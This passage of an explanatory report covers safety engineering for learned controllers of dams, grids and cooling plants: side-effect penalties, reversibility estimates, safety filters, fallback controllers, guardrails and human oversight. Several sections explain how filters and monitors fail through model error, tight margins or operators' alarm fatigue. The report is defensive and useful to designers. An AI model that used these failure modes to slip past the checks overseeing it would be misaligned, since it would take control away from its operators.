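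*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, with randomly generated worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Its first agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, with a single extra goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. It measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

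On four tasks, the penalised agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the side effects that an unpenalised agent caused. It earned 11% more reward than the unpenalised agent on the second task, which included cells that appeared at random, but less on the third.

A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state avoided side effects better on two of the three tasks without random cells. On the task with random cells, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. A reservoir is more like that task because its surroundings keep changing on their own.

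These results depended on the penalty's weight. A moderate increase made the agent more cautious, and larger increases made it stop moving altogether. The researchers tested agents mainly in the worlds where the agents had trained, and side effects tended to rise as the researchers added worlds.

The later paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to the supervision of AI agents and automatically adjusts its weight after each observed loss, so that the long-run loss rate stays near a chosen target. A utility could use such a rule for small, frequent losses, but it would be little help with a flood that must never happen.

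### Learning what can be undone

Computing which states remain reachable requires a model of the system. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the order of events in past records to estimate whether an action is reversible. If a glass is sometimes full before it is empty and sometimes empty before it is full, emptying it is probably reversible. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, breaking it is probably irreversible.

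One method trains a neural network on pairs of observations in random order to predict which came first. It has been proved that if state A comes after state B in only 1% of the recorded pairs of the two, an agent that moves from A to B and keeps behaving as it did in the records has at most a 2% chance of returning to A. Designers can penalize the agent for steps that appear hard to reverse, or have it reject those steps and choose again.

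In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, a network learned to rate how hard each move was to reverse, training on random movements that kept the pole up for about 20 steps on average. An agent that still moved at random, but rejected any move the network rated as hard to reverse, apparently kept the pole up for the whole 50,000-step test at the best settings. Two standard learning methods kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent crossed a lawn without spoiling any grass throughout its training, though it learned more slowly.

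The guarantee becomes weak when undoing an action takes several steps. If an agent picks each possible action at least 10% of the time and a move takes three steps to undo, the earlier state might come second in as few as 1 in 2,000 pairs. The network would then rate a fully reversible move as almost irreversible. In practice the estimates were much better than this, including in a box-pushing game where one move took at least 17 steps to undo.

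For a dam, the main difficulty is learning from operating records. If operators always fill the lake in spring, the network may mistake their habit for a physical constraint. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training on agents that keep changing their behaviour and act partly at random, but a town would not accept such behaviour from its dam. Their lawn agent also learned from random walks that had presumably ruined some grass, whereas destroying a marsh to teach a controller that the loss is permanent would be unacceptable.

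*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for looking only a short time ahead and for using one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent has returned to an earlier state, and adds a way to go back to such a state, which suits a simulation better than a real system such as a river. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier to detect states that an agent can't get out of by itself.

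People can also write down in advance how to undo each action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) does this for software agents by sorting actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those with no remedy. At a dam, reading the gauge might belong to the first class, switching on a pump to the second, releasing too much water and then buying some from a neighbour to the third, and flooding the town to the fourth. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has five classes, and its software asks for approval before actions in three of them. It treats each class as a guarantee that depends on the operator providing working backups, since the classification doesn't create any.

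### Where reversibility misleads

A model that is wrong about the system can also be wrong about what people can undo. The fishery model from earlier, with yearly growth of 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/100), predicts that a stock fished down to 10 will be back at 50 after about six years without fishing, so the decision to fish it down looks reversible. But if too few fish find mates when the stock is below 15, the stock will keep shrinking even without fishing, and the decision is irreversible. Records of a larger stock could not have shown this. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, at first for two years, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size.

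Comparing several models helps reveal a missing effect only if one of them includes it. A cautious operator could count an action as reversible only if someone has already undone it on a similar scale, but this rules out many harmless actions.

Restoring the earlier state also doesn't undo harm done in the meantime. A river that drowns a camper can return to its normal level the next day. A penalty on lost options would count the death only if the controller's description of the world included the camper. *Can You Undo It?* points out that people may remember a public message after someone deletes it. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife calculates its overall score from the state of the world after the episode ends, so the score may miss damage that heals before then. Designers therefore need separate limits on harm, such as a maximum river flow that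 applies however quickly the water would recede.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that these penalties protect the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects. A dam controller that holds the lake half full keeps its options open for a storm or a drought, but the town may need the water now. The paper first limits harm to the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its goal within that limit. It contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which learns a penalty from people's feedback and minimizes side effects within a set loss of performance. With a 5% allowance, a dam controller using their method would pick the least harmful plan that still delivers at least 95% of the best possible supply.

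Most of the formal methods also assume that doing nothing is safe. In the first section's storm, 52 units flow into the lake over four days, and it has room for only 20. If the controller keeps the gates shut on the first day, releasing the river's maximum of 10 on each of the next three days still leaves 2 units too many, so one day of inaction makes a flood unavoidable. Krakovna and colleagues described a similar problem with a car on a winding road. The car will crash if its driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in it adds no penalty when impact is measured against inaction. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but found it hard to define one for every task.

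The Teton Dam in Idaho failed in June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Engineers had planned to fill it slowly, but the spring melt arrived before the main outlet was finished. They could not hold the water level down, so the danger grew without anyone taking an action. An independent panel concluded that slower filling would probably only have delayed the failure.

In the 2020 paper, the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course, and harm that happens by default doesn't count as the agent's side effect. That is reasonable for a household robot that finds a vase already falling, but it is a poor rule for a dam, because the operator's job is to prevent floods.

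### Small steps, slow ramps, pilots and withdrawal

None of the works described here tested these penalties on a real dam or grid. Operators of large systems already use simpler ways to keep their options open, and the evidence for those comes mostly from conventional engineering.

The utility in the opening example could build a tenth of its project first. Suppose only a working plant can show whether the project is good. The small plant earns 10 if it is and loses 12 if it isn't, and delaying the other nine-tenths by a year costs 9. The average is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 − 9 = 46.2, compared with 12 for building everything at once. Building in stages therefore helps most when people can learn only by acting.

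Steps can be too small for operators to learn anything from them. If an effect is proportional to the size of the step, halving the step quadruples the number of measurements needed to detect the effect against the same random variation. Operators also have to wait for the effect before the next step, which may take hours on a river and years in a fishery. Even a careful series of steps reveals little about what happens beyond a threshold. For example, ten storms of 50 millimetres wouldn't have shown how the hillside behaves in a storm of 150.

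A ramp limit restricts how fast a controller may change its output. Many hydropower licences limit how quickly a dam can cut its release, because a sudden drop strands fish in the shallows. If the dam reduces its flow from 10 units a day to 4 in hourly steps of 1, the river falls over several hours and the lake loses only about 0.6 units of extra water. But in the same four-day storm, a controller that starts at 4 and can raise its release by only 1 a day releases 5, 6, 7 and 8. On the last day the lake overflows and the river carries 14, 4 above its limit. Ramp limits that protect the river in ordinary weather may need an exception for emergencies, and designers have to test that exception as carefully as the limit.

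BPA's second damping controller combined several of these ideas, with a capped effect, short trials and an automatic fade to zero.

In a pilot, operators try a change in one area and leave others as they were. North-western Australia's trawling experiment closed some areas and left others open, and the open areas showed what would probably have happened without the closures. A pilot can miss effects that appear only at full scale. If a utility switches off 1,000 electric heaters for two hours, the surge when they all restart is about 4 megawatts, too small for anyone watching the grid's frequency to notice. With 100,000 heaters, the surge is 375 megawatts. Engineers could predict this by measuring the heaters themselves. In RAND's simulated grid, a trial with three operators of each kind would have looked like a success, although the grid became unstable with six.

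Planned withdrawal means deciding how to stop before starting. For solar geoengineering, that would mean agreeing before the first release on how to reduce releases gradually. For the dam's new controller, the town could set a date on which the old rule returns unless the council votes to keep the new one.

Stopping an automated system usually does more harm the longer it has been running. The town can switch off the new controller in its first week and lose nothing. After several dry summers with a full lake, farmers have planted thirstier crops, and going back would ruin some of them. *Revisable by Design* recommends putting off irreversible steps, which here would mean not granting permanent water rights until the controller had been through a drought. The farmers might reasonably object that they can't invest in orchards if they are promised water for only a year.

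## Safety filters, fallback controllers and human operators

Pilots, ramp limits and planned withdrawal reduce the harm a flawed controller can do, but the controller still commands the gates directly. Engineers can put a safety filter between the controller and the gates to alter or block proposed actions that could take the system outside safe limits. They can also add a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood and takes over when the main one can't be trusted.

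Controllers that learn by trial and error need added safeguards most. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the system is "none intrinsic".

Most of the evidence for these layers comes from proofs and simulations. The exceptions in this section are a collision-avoidance system on fighter jets, which is conventional automation, and learned controllers that cool data centres and other buildings.

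### Checking for a safe way back

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a predictive safety filter that works with any controller. At each step the controller proposes an action, and the filter searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. The sequence must respect every limit, stay in conditions that the model describes well, and end in a "terminal safe set", a group of states from which a known rule can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter carries out the first action of the sequence, which is the proposal itself if the proposal was safe.

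Suppose a learned controller always proposes to release the town's 4 units a day, and the storm from the first section is coming. The lake holds 80 units and can hold 100, the river can carry 10 a day, and inflows over the next four days will be 4, 4, 30 and 14. After the storm, inflow will stay below 10, so the dam can release exactly what flows in, and the lake can safely be full when the storm ends.

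On the first day, the filter calculates the result of releasing some amount r and then the maximum of 10 on each of the other three days. The lake would end at 80 + 52 − r − 30 = 102 − r, so r must be at least 2. The same calculation on later days gives the rest of the table.

| Day | Inflow | Proposed release | Smallest safe release | Actual release | Lake at day's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
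| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 76 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 96 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The filter accepts the first proposal and overrides the other three. If it can't find a new safe sequence on a given day, it continues with the last one it found, which ends in the safe set.

But the filter uses its own model to find that safe path, and the model may be wrong. If the model wrongly sets the river's capacity at 20 a day, the filter allows the same late releases, and the same flood, as the earlier controller that planned with that limit. A filter built on the controller's own model will tend to allow the controller's mistakes, so designers have good reason to give the filter a separate, more cautious model.

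Small errors matter too, because the plan in the table has no margin. If 31 arrives on the third day instead of 30, no safe plan remains. To allow for such errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively for steps further ahead, much as tube model predictive control does, so that the real system stays within the true limits with a chosen probability. This probability is correct only if the model's uncertainty estimate is accurate.

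In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that steers the system back to where the filter works. This calculation always has an answer because it treats the limits as soft, so the system may break them on the way back.

### Slowing down near the limit

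Another kind of filter needs no plan. Let h be the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe limits and zero at their edge. A control barrier function is an h for which some available action always satisfies this condition, given by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. For a controller that acts in steps, a common version is:

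h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

Suppose the water in a tank should stay at or below a level of 100, and h is 100 minus the level. With γ at 0.2 and one step an hour, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth each hour:

inflow − drain ≤ 0.2 × (100 − level)

Water flows in at 6 units an hour, and the controller keeps proposing to drain only 1. The filter changes the proposal just enough to satisfy the inequality.

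| Level | Largest permitted rise per hour | Drain the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1, as proposed |
| 80 | 4 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 |

Now suppose the real inflow is 8, but the filter's model still uses 6. The filter drains 6 − 0.2 × (100 − level), so the level stops rising only at 110, where the drain rate matches the inflow. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition pushes a system back towards the safe set if noise or model error has pushed it out. It does so here, but the constant error holds the level 10 above the limit. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows a similar effect for errors in measuring the system's state. In general, such filters guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged safe set, which may be fine for a tank with a tall wall.

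Designers can subtract an allowance for model error from the predicted margin, as *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes. With an allowance of 2 an hour, the level settles at the limit of 100 when the inflow is 8. At the modelled inflow of 6, it settles at 90, which leaves a tenth of the permitted capacity unused in normal conditions.

The condition is also useless if the equipment can't meet it. If the drain can carry only 5 an hour, no available drain rate satisfies the inequality above a level of 95, and the tank fills up. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, say that the main difficulty is finding a suitable h when actions have limits. In the dam example, if h is just the lake's empty space, the filter permits a release of 4 on the first two days before the storm, since the lake isn't rising. On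 the third day, the filter allows the lake to rise by only 4, but it rises by 20 even at the maximum release. A valid h would have to account for the coming storm and the river's limit.

A filter can still help when its model is moderately wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a learned barrier filter on a machine steering between obstacles at 4 metres a second, apparently in simulation. The models assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the real friction was 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe in 3 of 16 layouts and the filtered system in none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe in 7 layouts and the filtered system in 1. The filtered system also reached its goal more often. With only 16 layouts, the safety difference at 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

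### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a high-performance controller runs the system until a monitor switches control to a simple, verified fallback. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this separates capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any action, but it may act only while the monitor's conditions hold.

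The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a state from which the fallback keeps the system within its limits from then on. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and to switch once the system leaves the smaller set.

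Suppose the dam's fallback controller releases 10 a day, and engineers plan for the same storm, which brings 52 over four days. The fallback can release 40 in that time, so the lake rises by 12, and the fallback can handle the storm if the lake starts at 88 or lower. If the lake can rise by up to 4 a day in ordinary weather and the monitor checks it daily, the monitor must switch to the fallback when the lake passes 84.

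This calculation also needs a model, but only of the lake, the storm and the fallback, which is easier to check than a neural network. If the storm brings 60 instead of 52, a lake at 84 ends up with 4 more than it can hold, even though the switch and the fallback both worked, because the threshold was calculated for a storm of 52. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

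Designers must also decide when the fallback should return control to the main controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain it to propose fewer unsafe actions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching back as soon as the danger passes can make the system flip rapidly between controllers, which wears out equipment. They describe designs that keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met.

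Some good fallbacks are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead checks each plan as it arrives. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In one test, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

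Filters built around a fallback tend to intervene more than they need to. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake and return to its own lane. If the car is halfway past a lorry, that manoeuvre would cause a collision, but finishing the overtaking would be safe. One method, model predictive shielding, checks only whether the fallback would work after one more step of the controller's plan, so it stops the car from drawing alongside. Another, gatekeeper, also checks whether the fallback would work at later moments, so it allows the car to pass. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper intervenes only when model predictive shielding would. But a filter that looks further ahead depends more on its model.

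### A learned controller for data-centre cooling

Google (2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling its data centres by up to 40%. At first the system only gave advice. Operators said they had learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out the advice took too much effort. Google then let the system control the cooling directly, and announced the change in August 2018. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the system was managing cooling at several data centres by itself.

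*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best remaining one against a list of limits set by operators. The data centre's local control system then checked that action against its own limits. If the AI system broke a safety limit, control moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could switch back to the previous rule-based control at any time.

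The designers also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Even so, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the system with past performance, not with another controller running at the same time, so changes in weather, equipment or computing load could account for some of the difference.

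*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, fairer test of the method, adapted for a university's cooling plant and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In one comparison, the learned controller and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that the weather was similar for both. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

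Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible combinations of settings and used an ensemble of neural networks to predict the results of each. It rejected any combination for which:

predicted value + α × ensemble's standard deviation > limit

Suppose the cooled water must not exceed 8°C, and α is 2. A prediction of 7.4°C passes if its standard deviation is 0.2, because the prediction plus two standard deviations is 7.8, but fails if it is 0.4 (8.2). The controller usually preferred actions with low and certain energy use, but sometimes favoured uncertain ones to learn from them, a mild form of dual control. Luo and colleagues say that the method keeps future temperatures within limits only if its predictions are correct, and that they made manual adjustments when necessary. An ensemble that underestimates its errors, as the robot simulator's ensemble did in Singh's tests, would let some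 bad actions through.

There is little public evidence of wider use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work in the two buildings as live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system might have used only predictive control. That seems overcautious, since Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their learning algorithm was similar to the one in the data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

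Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that companies' reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators would save. It notes that Google's 2016 figure is still the best-known benchmark.

Data center cooling is an easier case than a power grid. A server hall warms over minutes, which gives operators or local rule-based controls time to take over, and a mistake in one building doesn't spread to the next.

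### Guarantees about a modelled world

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

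For the dam, the world model might contain the water balance and every storm up to a stated size, and the specification might require the lake to stay at or below 100 and the river at or below 10. The verifier would check the learned controller against all of those storms.

The proof holds only inside the world model. A proof that the lake never rises above 100 does not rule out water eroding the dam from within, which is how the Teton Dam failed. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but someone has to know which effects are relevant. The engineers who left automatic generation control out of the western grid model before 1996 did not know it was relevant.

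The proposal partly addresses this. The world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification, and where possible it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few. For example, a model that allows any runoff between 40% and 90% is imprecise, but a proof that covers the whole range also holds for the soaked hillside. The drawback, as in robust control, is that such a wide range may leave the controller with no useful action that can be proved safe.

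Supporters can also argue that outside engineers can read an explicit model and point out a leak it omits, which they can't easily do with the assumptions inside a neural network. Operators can also compare the model's predictions with new measurements and switch to a fallback controller when the two disagree, although such checks miss errors like an incorrect river limit.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single world model with a list of theories, each with a probability that changes as evidence arrives. A guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

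Averaging over the theories would be dangerous, since the true theory might be one with a low probability. The paper instead uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth for long. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. This gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

probability of harm ≤ largest value, over all theories, of (theory's current probability × probability of harm under it) / (δ × true theory's starting probability)

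Suppose the guardrail must judge a release of 12. Under one theory the river can carry 20, and under the other it floods above 10. Both theories started with a probability of 50%, which hasn't changed because no past flow has exceeded 10. With δ at 5%, the limit on the risk is 0.5 × 1 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. The guardrail could put the risk below 1% only if evidence reduced the second theory's probability to less than 0.025%.

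The paper's tighter approach keeps only the theories that are still plausible, and the guardrail judges an action by whichever of them predicts the most harm. With the same numbers, the plausibility cutoff must be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. The second theory is well above that, so the guardrail blocks the release. A controlled test of the kind described earlier could show which theory is right.

The guardrail handles uncertainty among the listed theories well, but both results require the true theory to be on the list, so it offers no protection if that theory is missing. Designers also have to set the cutoff without knowing how much initial probability they gave the true theory. If they gave it 1%, a cutoff of 2.5% would be fifty times too high.

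In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its director. Its proposed applications included balancing supply and demand on the power grid.

### When people have to take over

Operators are often the last fallback, but they may not have enough time to act. In Spain, manual switching was too slow to help in the final 38 seconds before the grid collapsed. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car in non-urgent situations. A grid operator also has to work out what has gone wrong.

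In fighter jets, an automatic system can instead take over from the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fallback is a single manoeuvre, and pilots came to trust it partly because they all know it from training.

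The designers of an automatic system that keeps jets from hitting the ground ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to activate only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system also doesn't act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a failed navigation sensor could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull into the ground.

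False alarms are a bigger problem when danger is rare. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the safe ones. Operators would see about three false alarms a day and one real alarm every five weeks, or about 100 false alarms for each real one. After a year, few operators would still investigate each alarm carefully.

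Operators can also rely too much on a reliable system. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The company's operators relied on the software to tell them about failed lines, and for more than an hour they did not realise it had stopped, although neighbouring operators phoned with warnings. The blackout that followed, which also had other causes, cut off power to about 50 million people.

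The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the third problem, loss of practice, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the parts they couldn't automate to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest situations after long periods without practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The crew, now flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

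Some skills fade faster than others without practice. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a dam's staff might remember how to work the gates but not how to judge when a storm makes it necessary to open them.

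Regular manual operation helps prevent this, though it reduces performance somewhat. Luo and colleagues' trial used alternate days to make the comparison fair, but a utility could use the same schedule to keep its staff in practice and its old rules in use.

### Official guidance and European law

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The non-binding guidance advises operators to learn the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with other controls to fall back on. It also advises against letting large language models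 make safety decisions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their makers must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

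It is less clear which controllers the EU AI Act covers. As adopted, it defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller whose failure could flood a town fits the second part. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI system that monitors a dam's controller would be high-risk, but one that runs the dam might not be.
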